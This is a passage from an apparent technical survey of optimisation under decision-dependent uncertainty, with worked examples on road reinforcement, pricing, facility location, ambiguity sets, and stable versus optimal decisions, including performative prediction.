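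| Both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

If reinforcing a road costs 5, the expected totals for reinforcing no roads, one road and both roads are 16, 9 and 11, so the council should reinforce one road. In a robust model, reinforcement only adds to the cost, even if the uncertainty set depends on the decision, because both roads can still fail. Maintenance, in the earlier example, likewise made the worst repair bill rarer but still possible. If a reinforced road failed with probability 0.001, reinforcing one road would lower the expected loss to 0.04 but leave the worst loss at 100. If that probability were exactly zero, the expected loss and the worst loss would both be 0.

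A robust modeller could leave very unlikely outcomes out of the set, but the answer then depends on the cut-off. If the set excludes outcomes with a probability below 5 per cent, reinforcing one road is enough to remove the loss entirely. With a cut-off of 3 per cent, reinforcing only one road achieves nothing, and the council needs to reinforce both.

### Products of probabilities

Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a reinforced road and 0 otherwise. Road i fails with probability 0.4 − 0.3xᵢ, so the expected loss is

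100(0.4 − 0.3x₁)(0.4 − 0.3x₂) = 16 − 12x₁ − 12x₂ + 9x₁x₂

With n roads, the probability of a scenario is a product of n such factors, and the expected loss can contain products of up to n decisions. The number of scenarios also doubles with each added road and passes a billion at 30 roads.

If the council can reinforce roads partially, the formula is neither convex nor concave. Doing half the work on each road gives an expected loss of 6.25, while doing the same total work on one road gives 4.

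For yes-or-no decisions, the modeller can replace x₁x₂ with a variable w and require w ≥ 0 and w ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1. For longer products, one technique is the probability chain, which builds up a scenario's probability road by road. At each road it multiplies the probability so far by one of two known numbers, depending on whether the council reinforces that road. Each step is a product of a binary variable and a bounded quantity, which big-M constraints can express exactly. Bazotte, Carvalho and Vidal (2024), in *Solving Two-Stage Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty via Random Variable Transformation*, note that these reformulations need so many variables and constraints that they are practical only when there are few enough scenarios.

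The products come from assuming that the roads fail independently, which is doubtful for earthquakes. Suppose both roads always experience the same shaking, an unreinforced road fails in the strongest 40 per cent of earthquakes, and a reinforced one fails in the strongest 10 per cent. Each road has the same failure probabilities as before, but the expected losses are now 40 with neither road reinforced, 10 with one and 10 with both, so reinforcing the second road does not reduce the expected loss. *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities* (2024), which develops a method for problems with such products, acknowledges that independence does not always hold but argues that it does in many important cases.

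### Strengthening Istanbul's highways

In *Pre-disaster investment decisions for strengthening a highway network*, Peeta, Salman and colleagues (2010) study a larger version of the road problem. Each link in a highway network either survives a disaster or becomes unusable, and investing in a link lowers its probability of failure. They tested their method on data from Istanbul, which has a high earthquake risk. The method finds a local optimum, so a better plan may exist.

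The problem is hard partly because links can be substitutes or complements. The two roads to the hospital are substitutes, so reinforcing one saves 12 and then reinforcing the other saves only 3. If the roads lie end to end, so that losing either causes a loss of 100, they are complements. The expected loss is then 64 with no reinforcement, 46 with one road reinforced and 19 with both, so the first reinforcement saves 18 and the second saves 27. If each reinforcement costs 20, a planner who considers one road at a time will reinforce neither, although reinforcing both saves 45 for a cost of 40. A real network contains both patterns, as *Predisaster Preparation of Transportation Networks* points out.

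According to the same paper, Prestwich, Laumanns and Kawas found the first provably optimal plans for the Istanbul data in 2013 by bundling the many scenarios that have the same outcome. For example, if every link on the shortest route survives, the state of the other links doesn't matter, and the bundle's probability is a product over the links on that route alone. *Predisaster Preparation of Transportation Networks* instead treats the problem as a non-linear integer programme, with a special algorithm for the budget constraint, and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over earlier methods.

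### Scaling, mixing and reshaping a distribution

Viswanath, Peeta and Salman had already modelled the choice between two failure probabilities for each road in 2004. Hellemo and colleagues added models in which the decision changes probabilities continuously:

- **Scaling.** The planner multiplies the probabilities of some scenarios by a factor, and the others adjust so that the total stays at 1. If two of four equally likely scenarios are bad, a factor of 0.5 lowers each bad one from 0.25 to 0.125 and raises each good one to 0.375.
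- **Mixing.** The planner chooses the weights of several given distributions. This suits a population made up of different groups whose relative sizes the planner can influence.
- **Choosing parameters.** The planner chooses a parameter such as the mean. The modeller divides the range of the uncertain quantity into intervals with fixed representative values, and the parameter determines each interval's probability.

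For the last type, they use the normal distribution and the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The Kumaraswamy distribution has a simple formula for the probability of a value up to v, which is 1 − (1 − vᵃ)ᵇ. When a = b = 1, all values are equally likely, and raising a to 2 lowers the probability of a value below 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.25. The normal distribution has no such formula, so they use a close approximation that requires extra binary variables.

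All these models multiply a scenario's probability by the recourse decisions in that scenario, so they are not convex. Hellemo and colleagues tested them on investment in power generation, using the global optimisation solver BARON. They ran each model with 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 scenarios for up to an hour.

| Model | Runs solved to proven optimality | Time with 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 5 of 5 | 45 s |
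| Normal distribution, variable mean | 3 of 5 | 429 s |
| Scaling | 2 of 5 | 67 s |
| Kumaraswamy | 0 of 5 | over an hour |

In the unfinished scaling runs, the bounds already agreed to two digits. Performance depended heavily on how the solver divided up the problem. Branching first on the variables that control the probabilities helps, because fixing them leaves an ordinary stochastic programme. Leaving the products unexpanded when entering the model worked about as well.

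One of their examples shows why the planner should choose the probabilities and the other investments together. A power company can raise average demand by up to one unit, for instance through a campaign. Only one of ten technologies is worth investing in without this increase, but three are with the full increase, and expected profit rises from 0.009 to 0.134.

In the model of Abtahi and colleagues, effort reduces the variance of demand. The model needs no scenarios because demand is normally distributed, which gives an exact formula for the expected cost. This formula is convex in the facilities when effort is fixed and convex in effort when the facilities are fixed, but it is not convex in both together, so their algorithms alternate between choosing facilities and choosing effort.

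### Cuts that hold for one distribution

The L-shaped method, a form of Benders decomposition, is a standard way to solve two-stage stochastic programmes. Its master problem contains a variable μ for the expected recourse cost. Each round uses dual variables to add a cut, here a linear lower bound on μ. With a fixed distribution and linear recourse, each cut is valid for every first-stage decision x.

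When the distribution depends on x, a cut can be wrong elsewhere. Pantuso and Hewitt illustrate their method with a problem that has two distributions:

| Decision | Possible values of ξ |
|---|---|
| x between 0.5 and 3 | 4 with probability 0.7, 12 with probability 0.3 |
| x between 3.5 and 10 | 10 with probability 0.3, 18 with probability 0.7 |

Each unit of x costs 1, and the recourse cost is the larger of ξ − x and x + 2. At x = 3.5, the method obtains the cut μ ≥ 15.6 − x. At x = 1, this would require μ to be at least 14.6, but the expected recourse cost there is only 5.4. Pantuso and Hewitt therefore switch the cut off outside its own region:

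μ ≥ 15.6 − x − U(1 − δ)

The indicator δ is 1 if x lies in the region where the cut's distribution applies and 0 otherwise. U is a large constant. The lowest total cost is 6.4, which any x between 0.5 and 1 achieves.

Like M in the robust models, U must be large enough, and this cut is harmless only if U is at least 9.2. Pantuso and Hewitt's stated condition covers the cost under each distribution only within that distribution's own region, which would allow a U of 6.7. With that value, the method could stop at x = 2.5, where the total is 8.5. Their proof instead uses the highest cost over all decisions, which gives a safe value of 9.7.

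There are finitely many distributions, scenarios and corners of the dual problem, so the method ends after finitely many rounds. If some recourse decisions must be whole numbers, the cuts can no longer be derived from linear duality, so Pantuso and Hewitt use cuts that require yes-or-no first-stage decisions. A cut for an infeasible plan excludes only that plan.

If the distribution depends on 17 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible distributions. The cuts don't need a separate indicator for each distribution, because they can refer to the 17 conditions directly. *Solution of Stochastic Facility Location Problems with Combinatorially many Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2025) reports solving problems with up to this many distributions and hundreds of thousands of scenarios within minutes.

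In *Bi-Parameterized Two-Stage Stochastic Min-Max and Min-Min Mixed Integer Programs*, Kang and Bansal (2025) multiply the recourse costs in each scenario by that scenario's probability, which depends on x, so x affects the objective of the recourse problem as well as its constraints. Ordinary Benders cuts are then invalid because the recourse cost is no longer convex in x. Their method instead uses Lagrangian duality, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. The method is exact if all first-stage decisions are yes-or-no. On a stochastic facility location problem, it reached optimal solutions 18.4 times faster on average than existing methods.

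### The two parts of the gradient

If x is continuous, a planner can look for improvements by following the gradient, which lists how fast the expected cost changes with each decision. Let f(x, ξ) be the total cost and pₖ(x) the probability of scenario k. The expected cost is

J(x) = Σ pₖ(x) f(x, ξₖ)

Both factors depend on x, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇J(x) = Σ pₖ(x) ∇f(x, ξₖ) + Σ f(x, ξₖ) ∇pₖ(x)

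In these sums, ∇f is the change in cost with the scenario held fixed. The first sum is the direct effect of x on cost, averaged over the scenarios. The other is the effect through the probabilities. Since ∇pₖ = pₖ ∇log pₖ, it is also an average under P(x):

∇J(x) = E_P(x)[ ∇f(x, ξ) ] + E_P(x)[ f(x, ξ) ∇log p(ξ; x) ]

Statisticians call ∇log p the score, so the second expectation is called the score term. For continuous quantities, p is a density and integrals replace the sums.

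In the hospital example, suppose the council can reinforce road 1 by any amount between 0 and 1, at a cost of 5 per unit, so the direct effect is 5. With neither road reinforced, the score for road 1 is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75 if the road fails. Both roads fail with probability 0.16, so the score term is 0.16 × 100 × (−0.75) = −12. The gradient is therefore 5 − 12 = −7, and reinforcement is worthwhile. Without the score term, the gradient would be 5, and reinforcement would wrongly appear to be a waste of money.

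The omission can also lead a planner to a decision far from the best one. For the shop whose average demand at price p is 100 − 2p, expected revenue is p(100 − 2p), which is highest at a price of 25. Raising the price changes expected revenue at a rate of 100 − 2p directly and −2p through the probabilities. If the shop ignores the second effect, it in effect maximises 100p − p² instead of 100p − 2p², and keeps raising the price until it reaches 50, where average demand and expected revenue are both zero.

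With several decisions, the direct effects may not be the gradient of any function. Each step of the method lowers the expected cost under the current distribution, as if that distribution would not change. A planner who repeatedly re-optimises against the latest distribution makes the same mistake. If this process settles on a decision, that decision is stable but may not be optimal.

The score formula fails if x changes which values are possible. If ξ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x, its average is x/2, which rises by 0.5 per unit of x. The density is 1/x, so the score is −1/x and the score term is −0.5. The score term leaves out the values that become possible as x grows.

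Estimates of the score term from random samples can also be very noisy. Suppose the shop's demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 and the price is 20. The true gradient is 20, but an estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 478. Subtracting the average revenue of 1,200 from the revenue in the score term reduces this standard deviation to about 57, and leaves the estimate's expected value unchanged because the score averages zero.

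### Writing the outcome as a function of a fixed random source

Much of this noise disappears if the shop writes demand as 100 − 2p + ζ, where ζ has the same distribution at every price. Revenue is then p(100 − 2p + ζ), and its gradient for a given ζ is 100 − 4p + ζ, which includes both effects and has a standard deviation of only 5. The same change of variable gave the shop a fixed uncertainty set in the robust version.

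In general, the modeller looks for a random source ζ whose distribution doesn't depend on x and a function t for which ξ = t(x, ζ) has the distribution P(x). The problem becomes

min over x ∈ X of c·x + E[ Q(x, t(x, ζ)) ]

For a normal distribution, t can be the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal ζ, even if x changes both. Another general method is inversion, which turns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 into the value at that percentile of P(x).

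For each road to the hospital, inversion can use a uniform number u. The road fails if u is below 0.4 without reinforcement or below 0.1 with it. It therefore fails in any case with probability 0.1, fails only if unreinforced with probability 0.3, and survives in any case with probability 0.6. Combining the two roads gives nine scenarios with fixed probabilities, four of which can lead to a loss:

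| Road 1 | Road 2 | Probability | Loss of 100 occurs if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in any case | Fails in any case | 0.01 | always |
| Fails in any case | Fails if unreinforced | 0.03 | road 2 is unreinforced |
| Fails if unreinforced | Fails in any case | 0.03 | road 1 is unreinforced |
| Fails if unreinforced | Fails if unreinforced | 0.09 | both are unreinforced |

The expected losses are still 16, 4 and 1, but no probability depends on x. In the last row, the modeller can represent the loss by a variable that is at least 100(1 − x₁ − x₂) and at least 0, so the model is linear except for the yes-or-no requirement.

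This resembles the redescription of the repair problem, in which the owner had to know how reinforcement would change each possible bill. The planner needs to know less here, because any t that gives the right distribution for every x also gives the right expected cost, even if it misrepresents what would have happened to a particular road.

With a fixed source of randomness ζ, the planner can use sample average approximation, a standard method that draws a sample of scenarios and finds the decision with the lowest average cost over them. The same sample of ζ can be used for every decision x, whereas scenarios drawn from P(x) represent only that x. The planner could instead reweight scenarios drawn from one distribution, but Bazotte and colleagues note that a distribution that suits every x may be hard to find.

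Using the same sample for every decision can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose the council estimates its saving from reinforcing road 1, which is 12. The variance per pair of draws is 1,728 with separate samples for the two options and 1,056 with the same uniform numbers, so using the same numbers requires about 39 per cent fewer draws for the same precision. The gain depends on the choice of t. If a reinforced road failed when u was above 0.9 instead of below 0.1, its failure probability would be the same but the variance would rise to 1,856.

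Like other changes of variable, t may introduce non-convex terms. The source may also have more dimensions than ξ and need a larger sample. Gradients can also fail when the outcome is yes or no. For almost any given u, slightly more reinforcement doesn't change whether the road fails, so the gradient of the sampled loss is zero even though reinforcement lowers the expected loss. The planner then needs the score term or an integer model.

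Bazotte and colleagues show that for several classical distributions, a suitable t gives a problem that is convex once the whole-number requirements are dropped. They tested this on a problem that combines designing a network with protecting its facilities. Sample average approximation found solutions with estimated optimality gaps between −1 and 1 per cent within an hour on average. The gap can be negative because the bounds are estimated from samples. For most of the distributions they tested, the original problem was non-linear and non-convex. When the planner chose from a finite list of distributions, the original problem could also be linearised exactly. The transformed version took much less time than this linearisation, and its estimated gap was around 24 percentage points smaller on average.

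## Sets of probability distributions that depend on the decision

All the methods for decision-dependent probabilities need a distribution P(x) for every x, including decisions that nobody has tried. A council may have decades of failure records for its existing roads but only an engineer's estimate for a reinforced one. Distributionally robust optimisation lets the planner include such doubts. An ambiguity set 𝒫(x) takes the place of P(x), and the planner minimises the worst expected cost over it:

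min over x ∈ X of c·x + [ max over P ∈ 𝒫(x) of E_P[ Q(x, ξ) ] ]

A decision can move the set of probability distributions, as reinforcement does by making failures less likely. It can also change the set's size, because a planner may know much more about the effects of one decision than of another.

### Two roads with doubtful failure probabilities

In the two-road example, each road failed with probability 0.4, or 0.1 if the council reinforced it, and losing both roads cost 100. Suppose the council trusts these probabilities only to within 0.1. An unreinforced road then fails with probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and a reinforced one with probability between 0 and 0.2. The worst expected loss also depends on what the council knows about the chance of both roads failing together.

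| Roads reinforced | Exact probabilities, independent failures | Within 0.1, independent failures | Within 0.1, unknown correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| One | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 20 |

If failures are independent, the worst distribution has both probabilities at their upper limits. With one road reinforced, the expected loss is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. If the council knows nothing about the correlation, the worst distribution makes the roads fail together as often as possible. Both roads can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the highest probability of losing both is the smaller of the two upper limits. This is 0.2 whether the council reinforces one road or two, so reinforcing the second doesn't reduce the worst-case expected loss.

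Reinforcing a road costs 5. If the council knows the probabilities exactly, it should reinforce one road, for a total cost of 9. If it doubts only the probabilities, it should reinforce both, for 14 instead of 15. If it also doubts that failures are independent, it should again reinforce only one, for 25 instead of 30, so more doubt doesn't always justify more protection.

A fixed ambiguity set would have to cover both kinds of road, so it would allow any failure probability from 0 to 0.5. The worst expected loss would then be the same whatever the council did, so reinforcement would look like a waste of money. The standard robust formula led to the same mistake in the repair example.

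### The dual and its nonconvex term

When the correlation is unknown, every condition on the distribution is linear in the probabilities of the four outcomes: neither road fails, only road 1, only road 2, or both. Independence is not a linear condition, because it requires the probability of losing both roads to equal a product. Most work on decision-dependent ambiguity sets uses linear conditions so that duality applies. Rahimian and Mehrotra study sets in which the probabilities p₁, …, p_N of the outcomes ξ₁, …, ξ_N satisfy

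Σₖ pₖ gᵢ(ξₖ) ≤ bᵢ(x) for every i

with optional limits on the individual probabilities. The modeller chooses the functions gᵢ. For the roads, gᵢ is 1 if road i fails and 0 otherwise, and the limit bᵢ(x) is 0.5 − 0.3xᵢ. The lower limits on the failure probabilities have the same form but never affect the worst case.

For a given x, finding the worst distribution is a linear programme in p. If the set isn't empty, the planner can replace the maximum with its dual, as in the robust case:

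min over x ∈ X, t and λ ≥ 0 of c·x + t + Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ(x)

subject to t + Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ(ξₖ) ≥ Q(x, ξₖ) for k = 1, …, N

The variable t corresponds to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. With road 1 reinforced, the best choice is t = 0, λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 0, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 100 × 0.2 = 20.

The nonconvex term is λᵢbᵢ(x), where a dual variable multiplies a function of the decision. As with uncertainty sets, big-M constraints can express it exactly for yes-or-no decisions, and other decisions generally require global optimisation. When bᵢ is convex and non-negative, Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Polyhedral Ambiguity*, use the identity

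λb = ½(λ + b)² − ½(λ² + b²)

to write the product as a difference of two convex functions. If the recourse cost is also convex in x, this leads to a concave function to minimise, which is still hard but has specialised methods.

### Limits on the mean and variance

A road's failure probability is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 if the road fails and 0 if it survives. The road model is therefore a simple moment-based ambiguity set, one that limits averages such as the mean of an uncertain quantity or of its square.

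Basciftci, Ahmed and Shen (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Facility Location Problem under Decision-dependent Stochastic Demand*, use such a set for services like carsharing, where people are more likely to join if there is a station nearby. Let xᵢ be 1 if the firm opens site i. For each customer location, they assume that

mean demand = base mean × (1 + Σ mᵢxᵢ)

variance of demand = base variance × (1 − Σ vᵢxᵢ)

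The effects mᵢ and vᵢ are larger for nearby sites. Basciftci and colleagues assume that new stations raise demand and make it steadier, citing research on how customers gain confidence in a service. The ambiguity set contains the distributions whose mean and average square are close to the values these formulas give. Suppose the base mean is 20 and the base variance is 400, and the firm opens one site with both effects equal to 0.5. The mean becomes 30, the variance 200 and the average square 200 + 30² = 1,100. If the firm allows an error of 2 in the mean and 10 per cent in the average square, the mean can lie between 28 and 32 and the average square between 990 and 1,210.

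Squaring the mean creates products of pairs of site decisions, and the dual multiplies these by dual variables. The exact linearisation is therefore large. With 10 sites and 20 customer locations, there are 1,800 products of three variables. Basciftci and colleagues solved problems of this size in 111 seconds on average.

With 10 possible sites, Basciftci and colleagues' plans earned 12 per cent more on average than plans from the same model with a fixed ambiguity set, and left 96 per cent less demand unmet. With five possible sites, their average profit was 22,554, compared with 7,619 for the fixed set. A cautious planner who ignores how facilities affect demand opens few of them for fear of having few customers, and so loses the customers that more facilities would have attracted. Much of the gain seems to come from opening more facilities, because the two methods differed little when the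 number was tightly limited.

*Multistage Distributionally Robust Mixed-Integer Programming with Decision-Dependent Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (Yu and Shen, 2020) extends the idea to several stages. The facilities a firm has in one year affect demand in the next, and each year has its own worst-case distribution. Demand in different years is otherwise independent, so low demand in the first year gives the firm no information about demand in the second.

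In one of Yu and Shen's small tests, a firm can open one of three sites, which raise mean demand by 90, 50 and 10 per cent. The worst expected profit is 2,160 with the first site and 1,575 with the third. With a fixed ambiguity set, all three sites have the same worst expected profit, and the algorithm returned the third. Yu and Shen measure the benefit of modelling the dependence by comparing the optimal values of the two models. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the fixed model's value is calculated as if demand never grew. Comparing 2,160 with 1,575 is fairer, because both profits are calculated under the same assumptions.

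Yu and Shen also study sets that allow the covariances of demand at different locations to deviate from their estimates. They knew of no solver that could directly handle both integer decisions and the constraints on whole matrices that these sets require, so they calculated upper and lower bounds. The bounds were about 4 per cent apart in most instances with highly variable demand.

### Distance from a best estimate

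A planner can also start from a nominal distribution, the best single estimate, and include every distribution within a given distance, or radius, of it. One simple measure is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the road example, if the set for each plan is centred on the original independent distribution and has a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution has 0.1 more probability on the loss of both roads. The worst expected losses are then 26 with neither road reinforced, 14 with one and 11 with both.

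The decision can move the centre of the set of distributions. Yu and Shen describe models of this kind, developed by Noyan, Rudolf and Lejeune, as nonconvex and tractable only in special cases. Early tests of these models used a scheduling problem with one machine, two jobs and two scenarios.

Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, instead keep the centre fixed and let the radius depend on x. The dual then contains the product of the radius and a dual variable. This version suits decisions that make the planner's estimate more or less reliable, but it is a poor model of reinforcement. The set always contains its centre, so if the centre is the distribution for unreinforced roads, the worst expected loss cannot fall below 16, even if reinforcement makes both roads indestructible.

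Luo and Mehrotra also use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability moves and how far. Moving a tenth of the probability by 50 units of demand gives a distance of 5, as does moving all of it by 5 units. With a radius of r, the average demand can therefore be at most r below the nominal average.

The pricing example shows how a variable radius affects the decision. The shop's nominal average demand at price p is 100 − 2p, so its worst expected revenue is p × (100 − 2p − r). If r is 1 at every price, the best price is 24.75. But if the shop has always charged 20, it may trust its estimate less at other prices. Suppose r is therefore 1 plus the absolute difference between p and 20. The best price is then 20, with a worst expected revenue of 1,180, compared with about 1,108 at 24.75. If r grew half as fast, the best price would be 21.80. When the set grows with distance from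 the price the shop has always charged, the best price stays closer to that price, and faster growth keeps it closer.

### A fixed list of outcomes

These models usually assume a finite list of possible outcomes that is the same for every decision, so the decision changes only the probabilities. Luo and Mehrotra, and also Yu and Shen, point out that a decision can still make an outcome impossible by forcing its probability to zero. However, it can't add an outcome that isn't on the list.

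This is harmless for the roads, because the four outcomes cover everything that can happen, but it can cause errors when demand is uncertain. Suppose the shop lists demands from 40 to 60 because it has only charged prices between 20 and 30. At a price of 15, the nominal average would be 70, but no distribution on the listed demands has an average above 60. Unless the tolerance is at least 10, the ambiguity set is empty and the dual can give an arbitrarily low cost, as it did for empty uncertainty sets. At less extreme prices, the set may not be empty, but if the list omits the highest demands that a low price could bring, the model underestimates possible shortages.

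When Yu and Shen varied the number of demand values in the list from 10 to 100, some of their problems had unbounded optimal values. Costs in their model are bounded, so the ambiguity sets in those cases must have been empty.

Basciftci and colleagues add inequalities intended to exclude decisions that would leave the set empty. These compare the required mean and average square with the two lowest values on the list, the two highest, and the two extremes, but they don't always exclude every such decision. Suppose the list contains demands of 0, 20, 80 and 100, and the formulas require a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. All the inequalities hold, but every distribution on the list with a mean of 50 has a standard deviation of at least 30, so the set is empty. In their experiments, the list contained every whole number from 1 to 100, so this problem would rarely matter.

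A continuous range of outcomes would remove the need to list them, but the dual would then have infinitely many constraints, one for each outcome. Yu and Shen say they could not test such versions numerically. Luo and Mehrotra suggest starting with a few outcomes and then adding others whose constraints the current solution violates.

### Whether modelling the dependence pays

A planner who ignores the dependence has a simpler problem to solve and fewer effects to estimate. Rahimian and Mehrotra compared decision-dependent and fixed sets on a newsvendor problem and a facility location problem, using moment-based sets like those of Basciftci and colleagues. In the fixed version, all effects of the decision on demand are zero.

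In the newsvendor problem, a retailer sets prices and order quantities for three products. Raising the price of one product lowers its average demand, and makes demand for similar products higher on average and steadier. In the facility problem, the planner opens exactly 5 of 10 sites to serve 20 customer locations, and open sites increase average demand and reduce its variance. For each problem, Rahimian and Mehrotra generated 25 training sets of 100 outcomes, calculated a plan with each model, and tested the plans on 30 sets of 500 new outcomes.

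On the new data, the decision-dependent model's plans reduced costs by up to 11 per cent on average for the newsvendor and up to 7 per cent for facilities. These percentages are based on the upper ends of 95 per cent confidence intervals, so the mean savings are smaller. Savings were generally larger when the decision had a stronger effect on average demand. The decision's effect on variance made almost no difference in the newsvendor problem but mattered for facilities. When demand was more variable or the ambiguity set was wider, the savings sometimes shrank because both models produced similarly cautious plans.

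The largest figure in the study is a reduction of up to 65 per cent in post-decision disappointment, the amount by which a plan's cost on new data exceeds the cost calculated when the planner chose it. Some disappointment is normal because a planner who picks the plan with the lowest calculated cost tends to pick one whose cost the model has underestimated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. But a model can also reduce disappointment by giving less optimistic figures. Suppose one plan has a calculated cost of 100 and an actual cost of 120, and another has a calculated cost of 111 and an actual cost of 118. Disappointment falls from 20 to 7, or by 65 per cent, although the actual cost falls by less than 2 per cent. Rahimian and Mehrotra report that the decision-dependent model tended to calculate higher costs. Its figures were more useful for setting a budget, but the savings of up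 to 11 and 7 per cent better measure how much the plans improved.

All these results depend on how the test data were made. For each plan, Rahimian and Mehrotra generated demand with a mean and variance calculated from the same formulas, effects and base values as the decision-dependent model. That model therefore had the correct relationship between decisions and demand, and the fixed model had the wrong one. The experiments measure what a planner loses by ignoring a relationship that is known exactly, but they don't show that a planner who has to estimate the relationship would do better by including it.

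Using a wrong estimate of a decision's effect on the probabilities can be worse than assuming no effect. In the road example with independent failures, suppose reinforcement lowers the failure probability only from 0.4 to 0.35. A council that believes the original figure of 0.1 reinforces one road, and its expected total is 19, made up of 5 for the reinforcement and an expected loss of 14. If it had assumed that reinforcement has no effect, it would have done nothing, with an expected loss of 16.

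Basciftci and colleagues also generated their test demand from the model's own formulas, but in one test they replaced the normal distribution with a more skewed one, and in another they drew the true means at random from within 20 per cent of the assumed ones. The decision-dependent plan remained the best in both tests, each of which used a single instance. But the errors in the means were centred on the assumed relationship, so neither test covered a firm that systematically overestimates how much demand a new facility attracts.

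Rahimian and Mehrotra also designed the facility problem to bring out the difference between the models. If demand depended only on distance, the sites that attracted the most customers would also have the lowest cost of serving them, and both models would tend to choose the same sites. They therefore made sites far from most customers up to three times as attractive, for a given distance, as the most central site. The saving of up to 7 per cent applies when attracting demand conflicts with serving it cheaply. When the sites that attract the most demand are also the cheapest to serve it from, and the number of facilities is fixed, a planner may lose little by ignoring the dependence.

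Medium and large newsvendor problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve with a decision-dependent set as with a fixed one, and facility problems took 2 to 12 times as long. For facilities, both models were solved with the same version of the L-shaped decomposition method, but when the set is fixed, giving the whole problem to a commercial solver is much faster. The table shows average times in seconds for facility problems with 500 scenarios.

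| Sites | Fixed set, decomposition | Fixed set, solver alone | Dependent set, decomposition | Dependent set, solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 6 | 259 | 201 |
| 15 | 221 | 25 | 1,339 | 1,059 |
| 20 | 765 | 69 | 7,540 | none solved in four hours |

If the planner uses the faster method for each model, the decision-dependent version takes roughly 30 to 280 times as long to solve on the study's facility problems. Even the slowest group took only about two hours on average, which is little for a firm deciding where to build. Solution time would matter more to a retailer that changes its prices every day, since the largest newsvendor problems took about 25 minutes with only three products.

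## Optimal decisions and stable decisions

The models so far include the decision's effect on the uncertainty from the start. Many planners take a simpler approach: they choose what is best under current prices, demand or failure rates, and choose again when these change. If their choices stop changing, they have reached a stable decision, which is best under the uncertainty it produces. This can be far from the optimal decision, which is best when the planner accounts for how each possible decision affects the uncertainty.

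### A firm that takes the price as given

A firm produces an output θ (the Greek letter theta) at a cost of θ²/2. The price varies from period to period but averages 1 − 0.5θ, so the expected profit is

θ(1 − 0.5θ) − θ²/2 = θ − θ²

This is highest at θ = 1/2, where the price averages 0.75 and the profit is 0.25.

Now suppose the firm doesn't realise that its output affects the price. It sees an average price of p, maximises pθ − θ²/2, and therefore produces θ = p. The price then changes and the firm adjusts again:

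| Period | Output | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.234 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 |

In period 2 the firm happens to produce the optimal output, but it sees a price of 0.75 and expands. Its output approaches 2/3, where the average price is also 2/3 and the firm has no reason to change its output. Profit at that level is 11 per cent below the optimum. The firm has followed only the direct part of the gradient and ignored the part that comes from its output's effect on the probabilities.

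Repetition may also fail to settle. If the price averages 1 − 1.2θ, the optimal output is 0.294, with a profit of 0.147. The stable output is 0.455, with a profit of 0.103, but the firm won't reach it by repetition unless it starts there. From 0.5 its output goes to 0.4, 0.52, 0.376 and 0.549, and its distance from the stable output grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. Since output can't be negative, the firm ends up alternating between producing nothing and producing 1, which it can sell only at a loss.

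### Protection that no stable plan includes

The contrast is starker in Nohadani and Sharma's road network. Strengthening C-B and taking the route A-E-C-B lowered the best worst-case length from 110.15 to 108.1, so the optimal plan includes strengthening if it costs less than 2.05.

The stable plan does not include the strengthening. Suppose the planner starts with the optimal plan and re-optimises while holding fixed the uncertainty set that plan produces, in which C-B can deviate by at most 0.2. Against this fixed set, A-E-C-B has a worst case of 108.1 whether or not the planner pays for the strengthening, so the planner cancels the payment. The limit on C-B's deviation then returns to 1, and the worst case on the same route rises to 127.3. At the next review the planner switches to A-E-F-G-H-B, which has a worst case of 110.15, and keeps that route from then on.

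The same thing happens with any measure that costs money and helps only by changing the uncertainty. In the repair example, an owner who takes the cap of 115 as given would save 10 by not reinforcing. A town reasons this way if it stops maintaining its flood defences because it hasn't flooded lately. Stability is therefore a poor goal for protective investment. It makes more sense when a decision has some other purpose and changes the uncertainty only as a side effect.

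### Models that change the data they predict

Predictive models often have such side effects. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. Organisations usually respond to changes in their data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to recent data and deploying the new version.

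Perdomo and colleagues call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict, and they defined the two solution concepts for this setting. Let θ now stand for the model's parameters, ξ for the data, ℓ(θ, ξ) for the loss, which measures the model's error, and P(θ) for the distribution of the data once the model is in use. A performatively optimal model θ_O and a performatively stable model θ_S satisfy

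θ_O minimises E_P(θ)[ ℓ(θ, ξ) ] over all θ

θ_S minimises E_P(θ_S)[ ℓ(θ, ξ) ] over all θ

The definition of θ_O uses a distribution that changes with each θ considered, while the definition of θ_S uses a distribution fixed at the one that θ_S produces. Retraining a stable model on data from that fixed distribution therefore gives the same model.

Their illustration is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The number ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results when X is 1 are:

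| Model | Forecast of heads | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

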